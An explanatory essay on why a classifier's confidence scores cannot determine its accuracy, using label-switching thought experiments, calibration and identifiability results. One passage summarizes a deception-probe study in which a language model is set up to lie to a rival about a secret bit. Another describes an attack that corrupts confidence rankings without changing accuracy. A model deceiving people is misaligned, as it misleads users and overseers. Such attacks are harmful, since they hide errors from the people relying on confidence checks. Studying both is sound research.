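# Model Belief and Model Performance: What Label-Switching Thought Experiments Show About Confidence Measures

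## Scores, labels, confidence and accuracy in a trained classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into named categories. Most classifiers also attach a number to each answer, meant as a degree of confidence. The number comes from scores inside a neural network, while the names come from a separate table. Shuffling the table after training would therefore leave every confidence figure unchanged, but accuracy could fall from near perfect to near zero. This raises the questions of what the confidence figures measure and whether they should count as the model's beliefs.

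### Network, label map and answer key

The puzzle requires distinguishing three things that people often lump together as "the model". The network takes an input and produces a score for each of its output units. The label map gives each unit a name, so that a high score on unit 1 is reported as "cat". The answer key is a list of correct names that people write, and an answer counts as right when it matches the key.

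In working code, the class names are stored separately from the network. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the documentation for a widely used collection of image models, includes a short program that runs a photograph through a network, turns the scores into probabilities and finds the position of the largest one. The program then looks up that position in a list called "categories" and prints the word stored there. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the same kind of list as a configuration setting that maps each index to a label. A user could edit either list without changing the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine how inputs become scores.

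Hugging Face also has a setting for the reverse mapping, from names to positions, which training requires. An image network never receives the word "cat", so someone has to convert the word in the training data into "unit 1" before the network can learn from it.

Papers on confidence can leave the label map out of their mathematics because they use the same class numbering for the output units and the answer key. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), for instance, counts an error whenever the number of the winning unit differs from the number in the key. This shorthand is sensible as long as the numbering stays fixed, but it hides the label map, which is what the thought experiment changes.

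### From scores to a named answer

The raw scores from the network's last layer are its logits. They can be negative, they can exceed one, and they need not add up to anything in particular. Suppose that units 1, 2 and 3 carry the names "cat", "dog" and "fox", and that a photograph produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function converts logits $z_k$ into probabilities $p_k$ by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

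$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The highest-score rule picks unit 1, which the label map turns into "cat". That answer is right if the answer key has "cat" for this photograph and wrong if it has "fox", but the numbers above are the same in both cases.

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, treat the probabilities and the rule for choosing among them as two building blocks. Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, for example, raises unit 1's probability from 0.665 to 0.867, but unit 1 is still chosen. Doubling the logits for every photograph raises confidence without changing any answers, so accuracy stays the same. By contrast, the label switch changes accuracy without changing confidence.

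### Confidence measures that use only the scores

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, name two common ways of reading uncertainty off a softmax output: the highest probability and the entropy. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

and it runs from 0, when one class has everything, to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ when three classes share equally. Low entropy means high confidence. Another popular measure is the gap between the two largest probabilities. For the photograph above, the highest probability is 0.665, the gap is 0.420 and the entropy is 0.83.

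These measures can differ on which of two answers deserves more confidence. Kuboyama (2026) gives an example in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* with two images, both of which have class 1 as the highest-scoring class.

| Image | Softmax probabilities | Highest probability | Top-two gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph above | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.420 | 0.83 |
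| Kuboyama, first image | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Kuboyama, second image | 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Highest probability and entropy both rate the classifier's answer for the first of Kuboyama's images as safer. The gap between the top two probabilities instead favors the second image, because its second-highest probability is much further below its highest. These measures cannot disagree when there are only two classes. The gap is then $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the probability of either class, and *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) gives the entropy as roughly $\ln 2$ minus half the squared gap, so a larger gap always goes with lower entropy.

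How much the choice of measure matters in practice depends on the task. On a ten-class image set, Gogulapati found that highest probability and entropy put the test images in almost the same order, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000. Kuboyama tested all three measures on four pairings of a network with an image set to see which was best for choosing the answers to accept first, and each measure did best on at least one pairing.

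Some confidence measures are computed directly from the logits $z_k$, without the softmax. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), a paper on classifying music, includes one of these, the energy score, $-\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the energy is −2.41. Adding 5 to all three leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits, but it lowers the energy to −7.41, which counts as higher confidence.

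All of these are score-only measures, meaning rules that compute a confidence from the network's scores or internal states without using the answer key. Gogulapati also tried a measure that is not score-only, the distance between an image's internal features and the average features of images that the network had correctly classified as the same class. Score-only measures can use internal features, but this one also needs an answer key to identify the correctly classified images.

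### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the named answer matches the answer key. Write $L$ for the label map and $a(x_i)$ for the key's entry for input $x_i$, and over $N$ inputs

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{L(\arg\max_k z_k(x_i)) = a(x_i)\},$$

where the bold 1 counts one for a match and zero otherwise. The network, the label map and the key all appear in this formula. Only the network appears in the formulas for confidence.

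Calibration connects the two. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, uses the example of ten answers, each given at 0.7, of which seven are correct. That set is perfectly calibrated. No single answer at 0.7 can be, since it is either right (and 0.3 too low) or wrong (and 0.7 too high). Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. In symbols, among all inputs whose winning probability is $q$,

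$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

for every value of $q$.

Real classifiers rarely give exactly the same confidence twice, so researchers group answers into bins of similar confidence. They take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect. This measure usually covers only the class the model predicts. Lane distinguishes two stricter versions. Class-wise calibration would also require that images given 0.245 for "dog" turn out to be dogs about a quarter of the time. Full multiclass calibration would require that, among images given the same three probabilities, the three classes occur in those proportions.

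A calibrated classifier can still be useless. If three classes are equally common, a classifier that assigns each one a probability of one third for every photograph is perfectly calibrated but right only a third of the time. Unlike measures computed from the scores alone, calibration also depends on the answer key.

Gogulapati's experiment shows a typical mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Gogulapati trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On 1,000 held-out images, the network's highest softmax probability averaged 0.981, but it classified 92.4% of the images correctly, so it was overconfident by nearly six points. On the official test set of 10,000 images, it classified 9,292 correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.0488.

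The same scores still ranked answers very well by how likely they were to be correct. Only 8 of the 5,000 test images with the lowest entropy were misclassified, and the other 700 errors were all in the less confident half. Scores can overstate how often answers are correct and still be a good guide to which answers to check. These results come from one training run on one dataset, so the exact size of the gap should not carry much weight.

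Neural networks are not always overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested several generations of image models on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, and found that the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, reached 86.2% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an error of 0.038. A more accurate model can therefore be worse calibrated, even when its outputs are correctly labelled.

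### Two readings of a softmax probability

The photograph's score of 0.665 for "cat" is also ambiguous. Baan and colleagues point out that researchers use such numbers in two ways and often shift between them.

The winning probability of 0.665 can be read as a forecast that the model's answer is right. Testing this takes many photographs with winning probabilities near 0.665 and one label each, and about two thirds of the model's answers should match those labels. The number can also be read as the share of people who would label this photograph "cat". In that case, if a thousand people saw it, about 665 should label it "cat", 245 "dog" and 90 "fox". The usual explanation of calibration, that an event given 70% should happen 70% of the time, fits both readings, because the "event" could be the model's answer being right or a person choosing that label.

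The readings can differ widely. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a photograph a cat and 40 call it a dog, and the answer key records only the majority label, as is common. "Cat" is then the correct answer. A model that is good at predicting majorities could give "cat" a score of 0.99 and be well calibrated, but 0.99 would be a poor estimate of the share of people who call the photograph a cat.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that where people have good reason to disagree, a classifier should be trained on the spread of their labels, because a majority vote discards information. They trained small classifiers on three datasets with several labels per item, once on the full spread and once on the majority label. Training on the spread brought the models' probabilities closer to the annotators' on all three datasets. The paper reports an average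 reduction in divergence of 32%, but its figures for the three datasets give reductions of about 32%, 13% and 16%. Accuracy rose from 51.75% to 55.30% on one dataset and did not change significantly on the others. This matters for the label-switching argument because people make the answer key, and they often discard disagreement in doing so.

Baan and colleagues think ordinary training gives little support to the forecast reading. Training fits one function from inputs to probabilities, usually using one label per item, and has no way to represent uncertainty about that function. At best, the probabilities track variation in the labels. Pearce and colleagues describe a similar limit with handwritten digits. A softmax layer can learn to split its probability when a digit could be a 1 or a 7, but nothing in the layer by itself makes confidence fall when the input is a picture of a shirt.

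That argument is sound, but softmax confidence performs better in practice than the theory would suggest. Pearce and colleagues report that it separates familiar from unfamiliar images with scores of 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures, where guessing would score 50%. They attribute part of this to deep networks filtering out features irrelevant to their task, which tends to push unfamiliar inputs towards the low-confidence region. The forecast reading thus has some empirical support, even if training did not aim for it.

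Language models, which assign probabilities to the next piece of text, make the ambiguity worse. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish three targets for these probabilities, using the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates text should match how often people write "heads", even if that isn't 60%. A model trained to give the best answer should put all its probability on heads, because that guess is right most often. A model meant to estimate the event should give heads 0.6. Under the highest-score rule, the second and third models both name heads on every toss and are right 60% of the time, but the second has a confidence of 1 and the third 0.6.

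## The label-switching argument, step by step

A score of 0.665 might be a forecast or an estimate of how people would vote. Either way, it is a score for "cat" only because of the label map. In the label-switching argument, someone rearranges that map after training and changes nothing else.

1. A trained network computes its scores from the input and its weights. The label map plays no part in the computation.
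2. A score-only measure computes confidence from those scores, or from other states inside the network, and from nothing else.
3. A label switch rearranges the names on the output units. The inputs, the weights and the answer key stay as they were.
4. So every score-only measure gives every input the same confidence before and after the switch.
5. Accuracy does depend on the label map, and for some networks a switch takes it from near perfect to near zero.
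6. Therefore two classifiers can agree on every score-only measure, for every input, and still differ in accuracy by almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

Therefore, no formula for calculating accuracy from scores can work for every classifier. Such a formula would receive the same scores before and after the switch, so it would give the same accuracy for both, and at least one of those answers would be wrong. More unlabelled images would not help, because their scores would also be the same both times.

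Researchers sometimes state the fourth step in passing. *ProSelfLC* (2022), which presents a method for correcting training labels, measures confidence by how far the probabilities are from an even spread over the classes. It describes both this measure and the highest probability as "agnostic to the semantic class and accuracy".

The first step is true of ordinary image networks, but it can fail when the names are part of the input. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) studies small language models that choose among user-supplied options, each with a short label and a written definition. Three of the four models, from the LAYA family, read the label together with the definition, and their answers depended mostly on the labels. The fourth, VON, reads only the definition, so its probabilities are exactly the same whatever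 the labels are. The argument therefore applies to VON as it stands, but not to the LAYA models. When Azizi and colleagues removed the labels from the LAYA models' input, without changing any weights, renaming the options no longer made any difference.

### Two ways to make the switch

The simplest way to make the switch is to edit the list of names, so that unit 1 now carries "dog" and unit 2 "cat". Another is to leave the list alone and reorder the network's last layer. That layer has one row of weights for each output unit, and it computes the logits as

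$$z = Wh + b,$$

where $h$ holds the features from the layer below. Exchanging the first two rows of $W$, and the first two entries of $b$, makes the first two logits change places for every input. For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Logits | Probabilities | Winning unit | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1 | cat, 0.665 |
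| After renaming the units | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1 | dog, 0.665 |
| After reordering the last layer | 1, 2, 0 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 2 | dog, 0.665 |

A user would see the same wrong answer with the same confidence in both cases, but the two methods differ inside the network. Renaming changes no numbers there, so it cannot affect any measure computed only from the scores. Reordering rearranges the scores, so only symmetric measures, whose value does not depend on the order of the scores, are certain to stay the same. The highest probability, the top-two gap, the entropy and the energy score are all symmetric.

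A rule with a different threshold for each class is not symmetric. Suppose a user accepts answers from unit 1 at 0.6 or above, but answers from unit 2 only at 0.8 or above. The user would accept the answer for the photograph before the reordering and reject it afterward, although the highest probability is 0.665 both times.

Reordering would also affect Gogulapati's distance measure, which compares an image with the average for its predicted class. Suppose the program stores those averages by unit number. After the reordering, a cat photograph produces the highest output at unit 2, so the measure compares it with the average for dogs, and confidence should drop. This happens only because the stored averages keep the old numbering. Renaming the units would not affect even this measure, so renaming is the cleaner version of the thought experiment.

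### One hundred photographs under six label maps

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 photographs, and the results are as follows.

| Correct name | Unit 1 wins ("cat") | Unit 2 wins ("dog") | Unit 3 wins ("fox") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog | 4 | 28 | 1 |
| Fox | 1 | 2 | 30 |

The right answers lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is 30 + 28 + 30, or 88%. If we exchange the labels "cat" and "dog", the 4 dogs for which unit 1 won and the 3 cats for which unit 2 won now count as right. The 30 foxes on the diagonal still count as right, so accuracy falls to 37%. There are six ways to assign the three names to the three units.

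| Name on unit 1 | Name on unit 2 | Name on unit 3 | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | fox | 30 + 28 + 30 | 88% |
| dog | cat | fox | 4 + 3 + 30 | 37% |
| cat | fox | dog | 30 + 2 + 1 | 33% |
| fox | dog | cat | 1 + 28 + 1 | 30% |
| dog | fox | cat | 4 + 2 + 1 | 7% |
| fox | cat | dog | 1 + 3 + 1 | 5% |

In the last two rows every unit has a new name, so all 88 right answers become wrong. Only the 12 original errors can become right, and 7 do so under one rotation and 5 under the other. In general, a switch that renames every unit turns an accuracy of $a$ into at most $1 - a$. Gogulapati's ten-class network, which is 92.92% accurate, would be at most 7.08% accurate after such a switch. A small switch can have very little effect. For example, exchanging two names among a thousand equally common classes lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

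The six accuracies add up to 200%, so they average exactly one third. This is not a coincidence of the example. With $k$ classes there are $k!$ label maps. Take any image and look at its winning unit. The correct name sits on that unit in $(k-1)!$ of the maps, because the remaining names can go on the remaining units in any order. Each image is therefore right under the same fraction of maps, and so

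$$\frac{1}{k!}\sum_{L}\text{accuracy}(L) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(k-1)!}{k!} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

The proof assumes only that each image has one winning unit and that the image's correct name is among the $k$ names. It doesn't depend on how good the network is, so an untrained network with random weights has the same average. Training makes one map much better than the rest. In the example, the best map gives 88% and the other five average 22.4%.

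### Two classes and the reversed ranking

With two classes, there is only one way to switch the labels. The switch makes every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, so accuracy goes from $a$ to $1 - a$, for example from 99% to 1%.

The switch also worsens calibration. If a two-class network was perfectly calibrated before the switch, the answers it gave with 0.9 confidence were right 90% of the time, and after the switch they are right 10% of the time. If its original accuracy was 88%, its expected calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.76.

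The switch also reverses how well the confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

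Suppose a model gives five answers with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and only the one at 0.70 is wrong. Three of the four right answers have higher confidence than the wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.75. After the switch, the answer at 0.70 is the only right one, and its confidence is higher than that of just one of the four wrong answers, so the AUROC is 0.25. In general, the switch changes the AUROC to one minus its old value, because in each pair of a right and a wrong answer, the confidences stay the same while the right answer becomes wrong and the wrong one becomes right.

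*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses the same identity in a study of probes for deception. A language model plays a game in which it should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes on the ally conversations, where the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. In the rival conversations they are always opposite, so a probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to one. For one model, the probe's average AUROC in these conversations was 0.006 for the true bit and therefore 0.994 for the called-for answer. The probe's output is a score for the bit, not a confidence in the model's answer, but the arithmetic is the same.

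The probe's scores contain a great deal of information even at an AUROC of 0.006, because anyone who knew the ranking was backwards could reverse it and get 0.994. In the five-answer example, too, the AUROC is as far from 0.5 after the switch as before. The information is still there after the switch, but confidence is misleading to a user who doesn't know about the switch.

With more than two classes, the reversal is not exact because some wrong answers stay wrong. Suppose that in the 100-photograph example, all 88 right answers have confidence 0.9 and all 12 wrong ones have 0.6, so the AUROC starts at 1. The rotation that leaves 7% accuracy lowers it to 0.03. Exchanging only "cat" and "dog" lowers it to 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the 30 correctly named foxes have the same confidence as the 58 cats and dogs that are now wrong.

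Something similar can happen in deployed systems. Azizi and colleagues found that when an option's label contradicted its definition, the models they tested tended to give wrong answers higher confidence scores than correct ones. They warn users not to rely on a confidence threshold to catch the problem.

### Learning the boundary without the names

Research on learning from limited labels already treats class names as something to be learned separately. *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (2020) considers training data made up of pairs of examples, each marked only as belonging to the same class or to different classes. A network can learn from these pairs where the boundary between two classes lies, but not which class is on which side.

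Suppose that under one naming the network gets a share $R$ of single examples wrong. Under the other naming it gets $1 - R$ wrong. It misjudges a pair exactly when it gets one member right and the other wrong, so for independently drawn examples its error on pairs is

$$R_{\text{pair}} = 2R(1 - R).$$

The pair error, $2R(1 - R)$, is the same for an error rate of $R$ as for an error rate of $1 - R$. For example, error rates of 12% and 88% both give a pair error of 21.12%, so the pair error cannot be used to distinguish a good classifier from the same classifier with its two labels switched. The paper therefore evaluates the boundary by the smaller of $R$ and $1 - R$, which also stays the same when the labels are switched.

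A few labelled examples are usually enough to supply the missing information. If the better naming is right 88% of the time, a majority vote over three randomly chosen labelled examples picks it 96% of the time, and a vote over eleven picks it more than 99.9% of the time. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) divides the task similarly, using unlabelled data to find approximate boundaries and labelled data to assign classes to the regions between them.

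Researchers who look for truth inside language models face the same labelling choice. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe on unlabelled statements and their negations. The probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to one. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout would satisfy this requirement equally well, so researchers have to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true". *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) uses whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy on the test set. The correct answers therefore determine the labels, and the reported accuracy is always at least 50%.

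Burns and colleagues also described a way to use conjunctions to choose the assignment without labels. Swapping true and false leaves the rule for negation unchanged but changes the rule for conjunction, since "A and B" is false if either part is false. This method does not refute the argument, because it requires knowing how the statements are logically related as well as their scores.

### Changing confidence while accuracy stays the same

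Dividing all the logits by a positive constant changes confidence without changing accuracy, the opposite of a label switch. For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, dividing by 2 lowers the highest probability from 0.665 to 0.506, and dividing by 100 lowers it to 0.337, just above 1/3. Dividing by 0.1 raises it to 0.99995. Applying the same constant to every image can move average confidence to almost any value between $1/k$ and 1 while accuracy stays the same.

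With two classes, this rescaling also leaves the ranking of answers by highest probability unchanged, but with three it can change the ranking. The highest probability was 0.60 for Kuboyama's first image and 0.55 for the second. Doubling the logits raises these figures to 0.703 and 0.749, so the second image now ranks higher. Rescaling can therefore affect which answers a user checks first, even though it never changes an answer.

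Galil and El-Yaniv went further in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), deliberately ruining the ranking with tiny changes to the pixels of each image. They moved correctly classified images towards the boundary with another class, which lowered the network's confidence, and moved misclassified images away from the boundary. Whenever a change would have altered the predicted class, they halved the step and tried again, and after too many failures they left the image unchanged.

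The attack left the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image network, unchanged at 76.01% on ImageNet. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the error rate among the most confident answers and averaged it over every possible cut-off. That average rose from 7.0% to 45.7%. A random ranking would give about 24%, the network's overall error rate, so the confidence scores now ranked answers worse than chance. The attack did not require access to ResNet50's weights, because Galil and El-Yaniv worked out the changes on ten other networks of the same type. When they attacked a different network whose weights they did have, almost all of its 20% most confident answers were wrong.

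Like the two-class label switch, this attack can leave a network more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. The attack changes the network's confidences, while the switch changes which answers count as right. Galil and El-Yaniv also needed the correct labels, or a good substitute for them, to know which way to push each image.

### Measures taken deeper in the network

The highest probability, the gap and the entropy all come from the output layer, but the argument also applies to measures that draw on the whole network. Renaming the labels leaves every weight and internal state unchanged, so such a measure has the same value before and after.

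This reply doesn't answer a practical version of the objection. Even if no internal measure can reveal the switch, a deeper measure might still be better than softmax at telling right answers from wrong ones when the names are correct. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a promising candidate in predictive coding networks. These networks compute upwards from image to class, and they also learn downward weights that predict each layer's activity from the layer above.

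For each class, Cacioli's probe fixes the output at that class, lets the inner layers settle, and adds up the mismatches between actual and predicted activity, plus a term for the output. This total is the energy, and a low value means that the class fits the image well. The energy score computed directly from logits is a different quantity. The probe picks the class with the lowest energy, and its confidence is the gap between the two lowest energies.

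This appears to use much more of the network than softmax does. Cacioli argues that the energy of class $k$ is nevertheless approximately

$$E_k(x) \approx -\ln p_k(x) + R_k(x) + C(x),$$

where $p_k$ is the ordinary softmax probability. $C$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probe takes the gap. The remaining term, $R_k$, comes from the lower layers, and nothing in training ties it to whether the answer is right. The probe's confidence is then roughly the gap between the two largest log-probabilities, plus a disturbance.

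The softmax term appears because the inner layers hardly change as they settle. In one test, the energy fell only from 25.09 to 25.07. The mismatch just below the output therefore compares the features the network computed from the image with the features it predicts for class $k$. Training makes that mismatch small for the correct class, and Cacioli treats it as a stand-in for the negative log-probability that softmax already provides.

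The experimental results fit this account. The energy probe did worse than softmax in every comparison, including those with different training methods. On CIFAR-10, after 25 passes through the training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.766 for separating right answers from wrong ones, against 0.871 for softmax on the same network. The gap was smallest, 0.767 against 0.777, in an ordinary network to which Cacioli had added a separately trained set of downward connections. Adding noise while the layers settled made the probe perform even worse.

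This is modest evidence. Each condition had one training run, the main network had only 2.1 million weights, and the evaluation used 1,280 images. The derivation also depends heavily on the assumption that the upward and downward parts agree about the correct class, and Cacioli accepts that a critic could fairly suspect this of assuming the conclusion. The analysis does not cover networks with attention or skip connections, so it excludes most large models in current use. Still, the result is a good counterexample to the idea that a measure must contain new information because it draws on more of the network.

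The energy probe could reveal a switch in which someone reordered only the last upward layer. The downward weights have their own class numbering, and the probe overwrites the output layer before measuring anything, so the energies would keep the old order. The probe and softmax would then give different answers for the same cat. Reordering the downward weights to match would remove the disagreement, and renaming the classes would never cause it.

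### The weak conclusion and two stronger ones

The argument shows that scores alone do not determine accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result, that a classifier's accuracy on new kinds of unlabelled data cannot be determined without assumptions about how the data have changed.

It is tempting to go further and conclude that confidence is never evidence of accuracy. That does not follow, because evidence depends on what else is known. Suppose a two-class network is calibrated under its original names, and there is a chance $s$ that someone has switched them. An answer given at confidence $c$ is then right with probability

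$$(1 - s)\,c + s\,(1 - c).$$

For an answer with confidence 0.95, a 1% chance of a switch lowers the probability that the answer is right only to 0.941, and a 10% chance lowers it to 0.86. At a 50% chance, the probability is 0.5 whatever the confidence. The $1/k$ result extends this to any number of classes. If all label maps are equally likely, every answer has a $1/k$ chance of being right, however confident the network is. Confidence therefore doesn't help someone who has no idea which map is in use, but people who run classifiers usually have the map from training and good reason to think it correct.

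Confidence can also be useful evidence in practice. Garg and colleagues estimated accuracy on unlabelled images by counting how many had confidence above a threshold they had set using labelled data. Their estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. Switching the labels after the threshold was set would have made the estimates badly wrong, but the tests involved no such switch.

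The argument also doesn't show that a model's beliefs have nothing to do with truth. That conclusion assumes that score-only measures capture how strongly a model believes something, and that accuracy captures whether the belief is true. The second assumption is doubtful here. Unit 1 responds to cats just as it did before someone renamed it "dog". If its activity amounts to a belief that the photograph shows a cat, the belief is still true and only the printed word is wrong. If the unit's name determines what its activity means, the belief has become false without any change inside the network. Which description is right depends on whether the label map is part of the model.

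Even on the second description, the example shows only that the strength of a belief and its truth can vary separately. People can be as sure of a false belief as of a true one, but that gives little reason to think human beliefs have nothing to do with truth.

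## What unlabelled data can reveal about accuracy

People who run classifiers usually have information beyond the scores. They may have old labelled photographs, a second classifier, or a rough idea of how common each class is. Statisticians say that information identifies a quantity if the quantity has the same value in every situation that fits the information. Inputs and scores alone do not identify accuracy, because many answer keys fit them equally well.

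*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) gives an example of a label switch. A model learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, and then people reverse the definitions of 0 and 1 while everything else stays the same. No amount of unlabelled data could reveal this. The answer key changes and the label map does not, but accuracy falls just as it would if someone had renamed the units. A user who has kept some labelled images could detect renamed units by marking the classifier's answers to those images again, but could not detect the reversed definitions this way, because the old labels follow the old definitions.

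### Agreement between independent views

Steinhardt and Liang nevertheless showed how to estimate a model's error from unlabelled data. They assume that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent given the class. This means that, among inputs of the same class, a misleading first view does not make a misleading second view more likely.

The idea is easiest to see with two classes and three classifiers, one for each view. Suppose that classifier $v$ has the same accuracy $a_v$ on both classes, and write $b_v = 2a_v - 1$, which runs from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $A_{uv}$ satisfies

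$$2A_{uv} - 1 = b_u b_v.$$

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products $b_1b_2$, $b_1b_3$ and $b_2b_3$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $b_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. This makes $b_1$ either 0.8 or −0.8, and the choice fixes the other two. The accuracies are therefore either 90%, 80% and 70%, or 10%, 20% and 30%. The unlabelled data leave only these two possibilities, which differ by a label switch. Two classifiers would not be enough, because they give only one equation for two unknowns.

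The full method handles any number of classes and uses graded scores. Let $h_v$ be the list of scores from view $v$, let $M_v$ be a table of the average score for each name on inputs of each true class, and let $\pi$ list the share of each class. Independence gives the equations

$$\mathbb{E}[h_v] = M_v\pi, \qquad \mathbb{E}[h_v h_{v'}^{\top}] = M_v\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,M_{v'}^{\top} \quad (v \neq v'),$$

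and a similar one for the product of all three views. The left-hand sides are moments, averages that anyone can compute from unlabelled inputs. Solving the equations gives the tables and the class shares, but not the order of the columns. Reordering the columns of every table, and the entries of $\pi$ to match, leaves all the equations true. The order of the columns is what says which true class is which.

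To settle the order, Steinhardt and Liang choose the one that gives the lowest error, and they call that error the optimistic risk. In the three-class example, this would give an estimated accuracy of 88% under all six label maps, including the one whose true accuracy is 5%. They remove the ambiguity by assuming that the model already gives the right name the lowest average penalty on inputs of each class. The estimate is correct if this assumption holds. When they use the method to train a new model, they start from a "seed model" that satisfies the assumption, which in one experiment they obtained from 300 labelled examples.

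They tested the method on handwritten digits, combining pixels from three images of the same digit so that the views were independent by construction. They then dimmed the test images by increasing amounts, and the estimates stayed accurate. This result confirms the mathematics but does not show that ordinary photographs contain three independent views.

Independence is especially doubtful for language models, which often learn from the same text. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) examines what can be inferred from several models' yes-or-no answers about a true share, such as the share of comments that are toxic. If the models' errors can depend on each other in any way, every share from 0 to 100% fits the answers. Adding the weak assumption that toxic comments get at least as many "yes" answers as others does not narrow this range.

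Outside checks do narrow it. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a share $w$ of comments, and labelled data show that it catches at least a share $a$ of toxic comments and clears at least a share $b$ of the rest. The true share $\theta$ then satisfies

$$\frac{w + b - 1}{b} \le \theta \le \frac{w}{a}.$$

With $w = 0.3$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$, between 22% and 37.5% of comments are toxic.

Without such checks, researchers often assume that the majority is right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, fits a statistical model to the graders' votes and uses the majority to decide which label each inferred class gets. Swapping the two labels would leave its uncertainty measure unchanged. Another measure, based on how evenly the votes split, is zero whenever the graders all agree, whether or not they are right.

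*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two graders disagree on 20% of items, at least one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their error rates must add up to at least 20%. If they always agree, they could both be perfect or both be wrong every time.

### Why accuracy is as hard to find as the right answers

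Suppose someone knows everything about the labelled data from a classifier's original setting and the unlabelled inputs in a new one. Garg and colleagues prove that this information determines every classifier's accuracy in the new setting only if it also determines the probability of each class for each new input. The best possible classifier always chooses the most likely class, so anyone who knew those probabilities could build it. In this sense, identifying accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier.

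The proof starts with two answer keys that fit everything known but disagree about some images. Those images are more often cats under the first key than under the second. A classifier that answers "cat" on exactly those images is therefore more accurate under the first key, so the known facts do not determine its accuracy. The theorem applies to methods meant to work for every classifier, since two keys can happen to give a particular classifier the same accuracy.

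Assumptions about how the data have changed can make it possible to estimate accuracy without new labels, but different assumptions give different estimates. Suppose the labelled data contain 50 animals with pointed ears, of which 40 are cats, and 50 with floppy ears, of which 45 are dogs. A classifier that calls every pointed-eared animal a cat and every other animal a dog is 85% accurate on these data. In the new photographs, 70% of the animals have pointed ears.

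| Assumption | What stays the same | Accuracy on the new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The chance that an animal with given ears is a cat | 83% |
| Label shift | The share of cats, and of dogs, that have pointed ears | 87% |

Under label shift, cats would now make up 73% of the animals. Both accounts fit the same data, and *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that it is generally difficult or impossible to tell from unlabelled data which kind of shift has occurred. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume covariate shift. A change in what people mean by "cat" would violate both the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions.

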